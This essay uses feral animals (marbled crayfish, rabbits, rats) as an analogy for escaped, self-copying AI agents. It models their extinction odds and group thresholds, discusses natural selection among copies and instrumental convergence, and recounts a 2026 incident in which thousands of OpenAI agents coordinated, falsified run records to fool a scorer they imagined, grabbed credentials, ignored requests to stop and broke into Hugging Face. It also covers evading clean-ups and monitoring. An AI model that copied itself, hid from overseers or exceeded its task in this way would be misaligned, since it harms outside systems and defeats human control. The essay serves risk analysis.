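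Both sides were discussing how to keep a population safe, but an unsafe population may still recover. Australia's rabbit population grew from two dozen founders, far below any recommended minimum. Someone trying to get rid of agents needs to know instead the size at which a population will almost certainly die out, and for a species that needs no mates, that size can be zero.

### The crayfish that clones itself

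Marbled crayfish are all female, and their unfertilized eggs grow into genetic copies of the mother, so one animal in a pond is enough to found a population. Their parent species, the slough crayfish of Florida and southern Georgia, reproduces sexually. The marbled crayfish first turned up in the German aquarium trade in 1995, and *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation* traces all known marbled crayfish to a population founded that year.

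Biologists identified marbled crayfish in Madagascar in 2007. Over the next ten years, the species' range there grew about a hundredfold, to more than 100,000 square kilometres, which means it doubled every 18 months if growth was steady. Millions now live on the island. When geneticists compared the genomes of 11 marbled crayfish from Germany, Madagascar and a laboratory in the United States, they found only 416 single-letter differences in the parts they could compare. Despite this near-total lack of variety, the crayfish had stable populations in more than twenty countries by 2026, according to *Dnmt1 mediates epigenetic restriction of invasive traits in clonal crayfish*. The same paper reports that 70% of the plants in a global database of invasive species can clone themselves.

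The crayfish also had help from people in Madagascar, who carried it from place to place, and from the island's warm water and many rice fields. By 2018, biologists had recorded wild populations in cooler countries but no active spread. Nobody counts the pet crayfish that die after people release them into ponds. A lone animal can found a population by cloning itself, but most lone animals may still fail.

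The marbled crayfish is a much better model for a self-copying agent than a cat or a parrot. Like the crayfish, an agent needs no mate. It also doesn't suffer from inbreeding, because an intact copy of the weights works as well as the original, however many copies came before it. This removes two of the main reasons to expect a few escapees to fail, leaving only bad luck and perhaps the loss of cooperation.

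### The odds for one copy

Mathematicians study this kind of luck with a branching process, in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring and each of those does the same, independently of the rest. For agents, let *R* be the average number of working copies that one copy makes before it stops for good. If the number varies according to a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for counts of independent events, the probability *q* that one founder's line eventually dies out is the smallest solution of

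*q* = exp(*R*(*q* − 1))

The founder's line dies out only if each of its copies starts a line that dies out. If the founder makes *k* copies, this happens with probability *q* to the power of *k*. Averaging over all values of *k* gives the right-hand side of the equation.

When *R* is 1 or less, the only solution is 1, so the line is certain to die out. When *R* is greater than 1, the line has a chance of lasting. A population with ten founders dies out only if all ten lines do, which has probability *q* to the tenth power.

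| Average copies per copy, *R* | Extinction, one founder | Extinction, ten founders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.0002 |
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.0000001 |

A single copy can restart the population, and at *R* = 1.5 it is more likely to do so than not. If a clean-up leaves ten copies reproducing at that rate, the population will almost certainly grow back.

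*R* depends on how often copying works and how long a copy survives. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in a third of its attempts. If a copy could make 4.5 attempts on average before somebody removed it, *R* would be 1.5. At 54 minutes per attempt, that would take only about four hours. Outside a laboratory, success would be much rarer and the copy would have to last much longer, so nobody knows whether *R* would exceed 1.

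Extinctions caused by bad luck also usually happen early. Of the lines that die out at *R* = 1.5, more than half do so because the founder never makes a copy, and about 95% are gone within five generations. Guan and colleagues' worm took about a week to go through five generations. A line still running after that many has less than a 4% chance of dying out by luck alone, so anyone hoping that a stray copy will fail by itself should know fairly soon.

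These figures somewhat overstate the agents' chances, because the Poisson distribution assumes that copies have fairly similar fates. But defenders might find one copy within minutes and miss another for months. If a copy reproduces at a steady rate and faces the same risk of removal at every moment, *q* is 1/*R*. At *R* = 1.5, a lone founder's line then dies out with probability 0.67, and all ten lines from ten founders die out about 2% of the time instead of 0.02%.

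The ten founders may not be independent either. Copies that sit on one company's network, or rent their inference from one provider, could all disappear on the same afternoon. In that case they are closer to one founder than to ten. Animals show a similar pattern: Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, found that the number of separate introductions mattered more to success in a new environment than the size of each one. Ten agents in ten unrelated places would be much harder to lose to a single accident. (A dormant copy, which is stored but not running, could also restart a line after every active copy had stopped.)

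### When agents do better in groups

The calculation so far gives a lone agent the same prospects as an agent in a crowd. But agents may be better at breaking into machines when they work together, as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. A small group could then face an Allee effect much as bark beetles do. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, published a mathematical model of this possibility in October:

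*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*[*κ* *p*(*N*) − *μ*]

Here *N* is the number of active agents and d*N*/d*t* is how fast it changes. The agents repeatedly make a joint attempt to add members. Each attempt takes an average time *τ* (tau) and succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), which rises with the size of the group. A successful attempt adds an average of *κ* (kappa) new agents for each existing one. The group also loses a fraction *μ* (mu) of its members during each attempt, for instance because defenders shut them down or their money runs out.

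The population grows only when *κ* *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*, or in other words when *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*/*κ*. Suppose that the group loses a fifth of its members during each attempt (*μ* = 0.2) and that a success adds one agent for every two (*κ* = 0.5). The chance of success then has to exceed 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Suppose also that

*p*(*N*) = 1 − 0.9*N*^(−0.2)

so that a lone agent succeeds a tenth of the time. Setting *p*(*N*) to 0.4 gives *N*^0.2 = 1.5, and therefore *N* = 1.5^5 = 7.6. Eight agents are just enough.

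| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected change per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −15% |
| 4 | 0.32 | −4% |
| 8 | 0.41 | +0.3% |
| 20 | 0.51 | +5% |
| 100 | 0.64 | +12% |

The threshold exists only because the agents cooperate. If they worked separately, each would succeed 10% of the time regardless of how many there were, and a group of any size would shrink by 15% per attempt.

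The formula for *p*(*N*) comes from treating a break-in as a search through branching possibilities. Going one step deeper multiplies the work and solves a constant share of the cases that still fail. A larger group can divide the search and go deeper. Crawley and Tanaka call the exponent, 0.2 in this example, the collaboration gain. At that value, doubling the group cuts the chance of failure by about 13%.

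The threshold is extremely sensitive to this exponent. Lowering the exponent to 0.1, with everything else the same, raises the threshold from 8 agents to 58. Crawley and Tanaka fitted exponents to results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of difficult web searches, the exponents were between 0.11 and 0.33, which would put the threshold in this example between about 4 and 36 agents. On a test of exploiting software flaws, which is closer to what a rogue agent would have to do, they were between 0.025 and 0.069, which would put it between about 360 and 11 million. Each fit uses three data points, and neither test involved adding agents to a population. Crawley and Tanaka present their work as a toy theory rather than a precise forecast, and no field data exist to test it.

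Its most questionable assumption is that the whole group shares in every success. When a joint attempt works, a group of 100 gains 50 agents and a group of 10 gains 5. This makes sense if the group finds a flaw shared by thousands of machines, since every member can then use it. But if the agents steal one batch of logins, the number of new machines is the same however many agents took part. Large groups would then gain less per member than small ones, and the advantage of being in a large group could disappear or reverse.

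The model also holds the loss rate constant, although a thousand agents are probably easier to notice than ten and more likely to provoke a serious response. It ignores scarcity, so a population above the threshold grows forever. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge both simplifications and test versions in which agents in large groups get in each other's way. In their main example, the threshold is 463 agents. If coordination becomes so difficult that adding agents eventually reduces the useful work done, the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents and otherwise shrinks.

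The equation describes averages, so it also leaves out chance, which matters a lot in small groups. In the worked example, eight agents have a 41% chance of gaining about four members at the next attempt, but they lose one or two either way. About a quarter of the time, they would fail three times in a row, which would cut the group to about four, well below the threshold.

If something like this model is right, a safe test with a few agents doesn't show that a large group would be safe. In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a laboratory that tested up to 16 agents would see only decline. They recommend enlarging groups step by step in controlled settings and measuring how success changes with size. This seems sensible even if their equation is wrong, because OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem, but its published results on security tasks stop at 16.

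A lone survivor might get around the threshold, though. Crawley and Tanaka count a controlling agent and its subagents as one member and hold each member's computing budget fixed. But unlike a lone beetle, a surviving copy with enough money could rent more computing power and start a team of subagents.

The threshold also depends on how quickly defenders remove agents. In the worked example, a lone agent adds an average of 0.05 agents per attempt and has a one in five chance of being removed per attempt, so its *R* is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 and its line is almost sure to die out. If defenders removed only 4% of agents per attempt, *R* would be 1.25. A lone agent could then start the population again without help, although its line would still die out more often than not.

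## Do escaped agents change by natural selection, as feral animals do?

A population that grows back from the survivors of a clean-up will be harder to remove if those survivors had some advantage that their offspring inherit. If they survived only by luck, the new population will be like the old one.

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ from one another, the differences affect how many descendants they leave, and offspring tend to inherit the differences. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) applies these conditions to AI. They don't mention genes, so software could in principle meet them.

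### Seven epidemics at Lake Urana

Australia's feral rabbits are a well-measured case of natural selection. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus to control them, and the first strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Over the next few years the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues repeatedly caught young rabbits near Lake Urana, in New South Wales, that had never had the disease, and infected them with a standard, somewhat milder strain. About 90% of the rabbits died at first, but only about a quarter died after seven epidemics had passed through the area. Because the test strain was the same each time, the rabbits must have become more resistant.

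Geneticists later compared museum specimens with living rabbits. They found that much of the resistance came from many gene variants of small effect, which some rabbits had carried before the virus arrived. This helps explain why resistance evolved in less than a decade.

Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019), in *Getting Back to Nature*, find only mixed support for biologists' long-held belief that breeding had made livestock too uniform to adapt quickly after escaping. They also find that feral animals do not simply turn back into their wild ancestors. Among the feral Soay sheep of St Kilda, in Scotland, natural selection has favoured a light coat that breeders once favoured too.

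But animals can change after an escape without selection. *From wild to domestic and in between* reports that skull shapes vary more among feral rabbits introduced to distant places. New predators may have selected for new shapes, or the rabbits may simply grow differently where there are no large predators.

### Exact copies

Natural selection can't change a population of exact copies, because they have no inherited differences. Animals always have some. A human child, for example, carries several dozen new mutations. Software that moves large files usually corrects copying errors by checking the result against a short number calculated from the original and fetching any damaged part again. Boudry and Friederich give most computer viruses as an example of things that reproduce at different rates but have no source of variation.

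Identical copies behave differently because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. The most successful Qwen model in the hacking tests by Air and colleagues succeeded in only one run out of three. But a copy that succeeds by luck does not pass on any advantage, so its own copies start with the same one-in-three chance.

A population of one model therefore shares its weaknesses. Suppose that a certain message makes 60% of the copies that read it shut down. The survivors are no more resistant than the others were, so the same message should stop 60% of them the next time, and after five rounds only about 1% would remain. The rabbits that survived myxomatosis, by contrast, were on average more resistant than those that died, and so were their young. (Identical copies share their strengths as well. If one can exploit a certain security flaw, so can all the rest.)

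### How copies could come to differ

The weights are only part of what an agent passes on. Rana and Singh suggest checking AI systems for inherited prompts, memories, tools and adapters (small add-on files that adjust a model's weights). Agents could vary these by rewriting them, merging models, or fine-tuning (training a finished model further).

Some of these changes are much easier than others. An agent can edit its notes in seconds. Fine-tuning all of a 27-billion-parameter model usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 430 gigabytes, which is eight times what the model takes up at 16 bits. Few captured machines would have that much memory. Training an adapter needs far less, so a rogue agent that altered its own model would probably do it that way.

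An agent can also switch to a different model, as when Claude left behind working copies of Qwen. When copies rent the same model from a provider, the provider can replace it, which would change all of them on the same day. Such a population is only partly feral, because a developer still controls the model its members run on.

Agents can also inherit what their predecessors learned. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, later copies were better at starting inference when earlier ones had left them notes and code. Unlike rabbits becoming resistant to a virus, the copies could improve without some leaving more descendants than others.

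Agents can also pass notes to agents that are not their descendants. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out. TechRadar therefore overstates the difference when it says digital systems can instantly share a learned trick with their whole population and calls this impossible in nature. Among animals, new genes mostly arrive through mating. American honeybees of European stock became more defensive of their hives by interbreeding, according to *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals*, but bees that were already alive could not acquire the new genes.

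A running agent can use a new note at once if it can receive the note and is skilled enough to apply it. But copies on separate networks may have no contact with one another, and a small model can fail to follow good instructions. Wrong lessons can also spread as quickly as correct ones.

Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when lineages share improvements freely in this way, because a lineage no longer owes its success to its own traits. So this sharing lets a population of agents change quickly, but it also makes the change less like evolution in animals.

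### Bred or feral?

The argument about selection and AI began with companies rather than escaped agents. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will largely decide which AI systems people copy, whatever the designers intend. He adds that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning that AIs would pursue their own interests with little regard for people. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so on average it will earn more for its owner, and competitors will copy it.

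Hendrycks also expects AIs to evolve through several generations within minutes. This is plausible for edits to a program, but no one has measured that speed in agents that spread. Even the Qwen chain took nearly an hour per generation.

Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support the conclusion about selfishness. A dairy herd meets all three, since cows differ, they inherit the differences, and farmers breed from some and not others. The traits that selection favours depend on who chooses which animals breed. As Boudry writes for Human Progress, breeders usually kill dogs that attack people, or at least do not breed from them, so fierce competition to reproduce makes dogs gentler. Fierce competition in the market could likewise favour obedient AI if customers and regulators want it. But Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs would be a grave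 danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed with one another.

That reply is fairly convincing about AI companies' products, although Hendrycks's example shows that a buyer may prefer an AI that quietly breaks rules. It is much less convincing about rogue agents, which by definition have no breeder.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, focus on the case without a breeder, which they call the ecosystem scenario. They warn that cheating, parasitism and deception arise in this scenario even in very simple systems. Their examples include Tierra, a world of small self-copying programs that the ecologist Tom Ray built on a laptop more than thirty years ago. Ray made the copying slightly faulty, and the programs competed for memory and processor time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts how programs that Ray had not designed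 then appeared. Shorter and faster ones took over first, followed by parasites that relied on other programs to reproduce, and then by programs that were immune to the parasites.

Müller and his co-authors also argue that any imperfect control selects for whatever gets around it. Suppose, for example, there are a million copies, and 1% of them have inherited a setting that makes them run only at night, when fewer people are watching. Each clean-up removes 90% of the ordinary copies but only half of the night-time ones.

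| | Ordinary copies | Night-time copies | Night-time share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| After one clean-up | 99,000 | 5,000 | 5% |
| After two | 9,900 | 2,500 | 20% |
| After three | 990 | 1,250 | 56% |

The first clean-up removes almost 90% of the population, but a fourth would remove only 68% of those left. If the survivors then multiplied back to a million, the next clean-up would face a population in which most copies run at night. Imperfect controls are still worth using, since three clean-ups removed 99.8% of the agents, but the declining removal rate is a reason to vary them and finish quickly. The decline depends on an inherited difference between copies. If those that escaped the first clean-up had merely been lucky, the fourth would work as well as the first.

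A second warning comes from *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, published by the researchers' own institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. It explains that farmers have mostly bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which do not help them escape, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which might help it escape.

Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (May 2026) that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is poor because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas developers now train agents to write code and operate computers, the skills an escape requires. Boudry is more convincing when he adds that the ability to escape does not bring a drive to do so.

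The two sides also disagree about open-weight models, which thousands of people copy and modify for their own purposes. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farmers, who each bred their own crops without any central plan. He seems right as long as a person chooses which version to run next, even if that person is breeding a model for cybercrime. His comparison fails once copies start further copies that nobody chose.

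Boudry expects some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. But he thinks this is further away than the biologists suggest, and that it would lead to a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. His two main reasons are both weaker than they look.

Selection among escaped AI agents might only have to make existing behaviour more common, and a few generations can be enough for that. Australia's rabbits became much harder to kill in less than a decade because the useful genetic variants were already in the population. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty about deception and breaking into computers, so they may already have behaviour that selection could favour. One writer argues that a drive for dominance would have to come from programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, which may be true of a complicated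 new drive.

Boudry's other reason is that defenders have kept up for decades with computer viruses, which he calls the closest analogue to feral AIs. However, he and Friederich write in their paper that most computer viruses lack variation, which means that people wrote most of the improvements. This history shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers, but it provides little evidence about programs that improve without them.

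Both sides agree that the feral stage has not begun. In their July reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues accept that the self-copying seen so far is not a result of evolution, but they think it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### What evidence would look like

In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) argues that to show evolution has begun, researchers need evidence that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants, not just evidence that agents copy themselves.

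No published evidence from a deployed population appears to meet this standard, but several experiments meet part of it. The programs in Tierra evolved, but inside a closed simulation. So did the small neural networks in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, which learned to copy their own 100-bit "genotypes" and made mistakes that their offspring inherited. The researchers let networks that classified images better have more offspring.

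The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI agents. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Versions inherit changes, and some become parents more often than others. But their success depends largely on two sets of programming problems that people selected, so Boudry reasonably calls this breeding. The notes in Zhou and Freeman's tests were inherited and useful, but the tests did not show that copies with better notes left more descendants. Spore.fun's agents produce successors outside a laboratory, but people who buy their tokens help decide which agents can afford to reproduce.

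Even in a real rogue population, selection would be hard to prove. If the share of copies with a certain prompt rose from 10% to 60%, the prompt might be helping them, or the first agent to use it might have happened to land on a large, badly defended network. Investigators would want to see the same prompt spread in several unconnected places, or to give it to other copies in a closed test and count their successors. They would also need to know which copy came from which. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep such records of prompts, memories and adapters, but nobody would be keeping them for escaped agents.

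Cadotte's mathematical models show why this matters before anyone has proof. In one of them, selection makes a population more dangerous even though no individual agent changes. Suppose that 99% of a company's agents try to copy themselves without permission 1% of the time, and the other 1% try 10% of the time. The average is 1.09%, below a limit of 2%. If the riskier agents leave one and a half times as many successors, the average passes 2% in the seventh generation. The Toronto worm's longest line of descent reached seven generations within a week. A safety test of each type of agent would give the same result at the end as at the beginning.

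Repeated escapes add to the danger. Cadotte notes that a germ that spreads poorly in a new host can still take hold if it keeps crossing over, because each crossing gives it another chance to evolve. Suppose each escaped line of agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a variant that can sustain itself before the line dies out. After 1,000 independent escapes, the chance that at least one line has produced such a variant is 63%. Nobody knows the real figure for agents, and Cadotte considers the timing of any such evolution uncertain.

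### Will last year's trap still work?

The third expectation was that behaviour changes only over generations, so a trap that works this year should work next year too. This can be wrong for agents, whose behaviour may change faster or more slowly. If the copies are exact and cannot keep notes or change their tools, they may be more predictable than any animal. The trap could then work for as long as the machines around them stay the same, whereas the myxoma virus became much less effective against Australia's rabbits within a few years.

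But many agents keep notes and can edit their own instructions. A population of these could change its behaviour within hours, before any copy had left descendants, and so without natural selection. The dispute between Boudry and the biologists therefore matters less for setting traps than for predicting what a population would become after many generations without control.

Anyone who captures several rogue agents could compare them to judge whether a method that stopped one will stop the others. If their weights, prompts, tools and notes all match, it probably will. If the weights match but the notes differ, the agents still share the model's weaknesses but may have learned ways around some of them. If the weights differ, the agents may not share even those weaknesses, and a defender would have to test each kind of agent separately.

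## What changes when the escaped population can plan and hide on purpose?

A method that stopped one agent may fail against an identical one that has worked out what the defender is doing. Animals can be hard to catch too. In 2005, James Russell and colleagues at the University of Auckland described in *Nature* releasing a radio-collared brown rat on a rat-free 9.5-hectare island off New Zealand and trying to catch it. The rat swam 400 metres to another island and stayed free for 18 weeks.

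Rats are born suspicious of unfamiliar objects and foods, and they also learn from experience. A rat that falls ill after nibbling a fast-acting poison will refuse the same bait afterwards, which pest controllers call bait shyness. Pest controllers responded with anticoagulant poisons, which take days to cause illness, so a rat doesn't connect the illness with the bait. The rats could not prepare for the new poison because they knew nothing about it until they had eaten it.

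Camouflage is inherited and involves even less foresight. The snowshoe hare turns white as the days get shorter, even in years when the snow comes late and a white coat makes it easy to see.

An AI agent can prepare for a trap that has never caught any copy of it. Language models are trained on text that includes research papers on monitoring AI, and an agent with internet access can look up more. So the fourth expectation, that the animals do not plan against the people hunting them, fails in principle for agents. How much this matters in practice depends on whether a rogue agent would have any reason to avoid capture and how good agents are at avoiding it.

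### Does an agent have a reason to survive?

Feral cats descend from cats that survived long enough to breed, so they eat, flee and mate without needing any further reason. A language model is trained on text and tasks, so it won't necessarily try to keep running or copy itself. Most agents stop when their task ends. This difference favours people, and people who picture rogue agents as animals will tend to miss it.

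The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would usually try to preserve themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". If an agent will get closer to its goal by staying on, and can work this out, it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, whatever the goal is. For the same reason, it has a use for money, computing power and spare copies of itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off first, so it has a reason to stop them.

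One objection is that many goals give an agent little reason to survive. An agent that has to summarise a file by noon gains nothing from running after noon, and it gains little from surviving if another copy will finish the job. The argument also assumes that the agent puts its goal ahead of everything else, but developers can try to train agents to treat stopping on request as part of any task. Russell himself thinks the problem is avoidable. He argues that a machine that was unsure what people wanted would have a reason to let them switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was making a mistake.

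In 2024, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the argument, asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that the agent would have some tendency to keep its desires unchanged, leave less to chance and keep more choices open for later. He did not find that it would generally tend to preserve itself or gather resources, and he concluded that his results only weakly support the case for catastrophe.

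But people do not pick agents' goals at random. They ask agents to run a business, manage a network or solve a problem that takes days, and an agent can usually pursue goals like these better if it keeps running and has more money and computing power. The argument therefore seems stronger for the agents people build than for Gallow's agents with random goals. It still shows only that an agent has a reason to seek these things, and other parts of its training may outweigh that reason.

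Even if most escaped agents had no interest in surviving, a defender might mainly encounter the ones that did. If 99 out of 100 agents stopped as soon as their task ended, only the one that had found a reason to continue would still be running a month later.

### How often do models copy themselves?

Most replication experiments measure whether a model can copy itself when someone tells it to. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could do it, including one with a 14-billion-parameter model that could run on a personal computer. They also described cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction, or planned how to survive a shutdown command. These few cases are more relevant to motive than the 11 successes, because a system that copies itself on request is following instructions.

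In tests reported in September 2025, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory looked at whether AI models would copy themselves without being asked. They gave 21 models realistic jobs, such as keeping a computer service running under a changing workload, and put them under pressure, for instance by threatening them with termination. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to make more copies of themselves than the job required. Some of this may have been poor judgement about how many copies a busy service needs, but that explanation is less convincing in the tests that used a threat of termination.

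These results don't measure how often agents try to copy themselves in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to bring the behaviour out. The ordinary rate could be thousands of times lower and still matter. If agents tried once in every million runs, a company whose customers started ten million runs a day would have ten attempts a day.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides much better evidence about how agents plan together, although it involved no copying. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,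 reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

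Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. On 8 July one agent stuck on such a task found a way to leave messages in a software store that all the agents used, and asked for help. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had joined in.

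Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. That would have been enough to pass. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would examine the record of each run and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. OpenAI was using no such check. The agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning how it worked. (OpenAI's own account puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions.)

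The agents used something they had read to prepare for a pursuer they had never met, which a rat could not have done. But they were wrong about the pursuer, and their preparations were far more conspicuous than handing in the flags would have been. How well an agent can plan ahead depends on its information, so defenders have a reason not to publish every detail of how they look for rogue agents.

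### What the agents were willing to give up

The agents also made plans that outlasted any single agent. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated parts of them to others. Agents understood very terse messages at once, perhaps because many agents were instances of the same model working on similar tasks.

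Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the other agents. Others looked for volunteers among agents that had nearly used up their budgets. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs as a result.

This behaviour counts against the simplest version of the survival argument, since these agents were willing to give up their own running time. It fits the more careful version, in which survival is useful only as a means to a goal, and an agent can sacrifice itself if others will carry on. The prediction about resources held up better. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher quoted in The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), describes the internet access the agents gained as a resource they had grabbed, and thinks energy or computing power could be next. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about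 their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

A population like this could be worse for a defender than one whose members all want to survive. Other rats learn little when one is trapped, but if an agent deliberately walks into a trap and reports what happened, every agent that reads its message can learn from it, and only one copy is lost.

The agents may have been less organised than this account suggests. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, read most of it. METR warns that the model made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how well they coordinated. The transcripts also show agents getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to stop.

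Some agents read the messages, concluded that the attack was wrong and left. A few tried to obstruct the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% took part.

### Poor hiding, slow discovery

The agents put a lot of effort into changing the records of what they had done. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the record differs somewhere from what happened. Every example the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. The target was nearly always the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They did not alter their written reasoning, even though it described their plans openly.

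Even so, OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, twelve days after the first message and four days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. It had missed earlier signs. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff found a group of agents using the same software store as a message board and decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity overloaded the store. OpenAI rebuilt it on 6 July, which happened to erase the messages, but agents in the next round of tests had a new board running two days later. During training, the model had picked up the habit of leaving notes for other agents, and erasing the messages did not change that.

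The agents also left behind material that other agents could use. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code from the earlier attack in the store and used them to regain administrator access. They could continue the first group's work without being copies of it or sharing its weights.

The attack on Hugging Face had already faded by then. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all eleven main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. It then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July.

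As far as anyone has reported, the weights never left OpenAI's machines. The agents ran commands on other companies' computers, but their inference ran at OpenAI, which could stop it once it knew what was happening. The population also didn't grow by reproduction, because OpenAI had started the runs itself.

### Was it "rogue"?

Other experts share Vishal Misra's dislike of the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the agent did what people had asked, and cheated to do it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, made a similar point to Fortune (2026), saying he thought the agent was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do and was not trying to break things. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research,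 accepts "rogue" if it means that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that the model had malicious goals of its own.

Hobbhahn's position fits the transcripts best. In the reasoning that METR and OpenAI published a month after Fortune's article, agents noted that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised, then went ahead. This contradicts the article's suggestion that the AI did not know it was hacking. In the sense used here, the agents were rogue for about a week and a half, while nobody at OpenAI controlled what they did.

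Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues that talk of rogue machines credits the models with intentions they do not have and excuses OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering that would have prevented the incident. Much of what OpenAI has since published supports her point about the engineering. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it already had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but was not using it on these tests. The current version of that system would have alerted OpenAI's security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

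The agents escaped partly because their containment was weak, so we can learn little from the incident about how good they are at escaping. But there was some containment, and the agents got through it by combining several security flaws that nobody had known about.

The model's behavior also depended on its instructions and harness. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the ones its customers' agents use, the model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about agents that stay under control, but less so about rogue agents, which might be able to choose their own harness and rewrite their instructions.

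### Starting is easier than lasting

Before the break-in, METR had studied whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the agents they were using internally. As part of the work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to work out how an evil version of Claude could start a rogue deployment unnoticed, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

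METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) restates its conclusion from May that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR also expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The events of July are broadly consistent with this. The agents built a large unauthorised operation while nobody was looking for it, and it did not last once people started looking. But the episode was a poor test of the second half of METR's finding, because the agents were not trying to hide from people.

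Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, thinks the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had tried. In late August she predicted that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company (Cotra, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). In her scenario, the agents then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published in September, was more cautious. It listed long-term planning, hiding and resisting shutdown among the things AI would have to get much better at before humanity could lose control.

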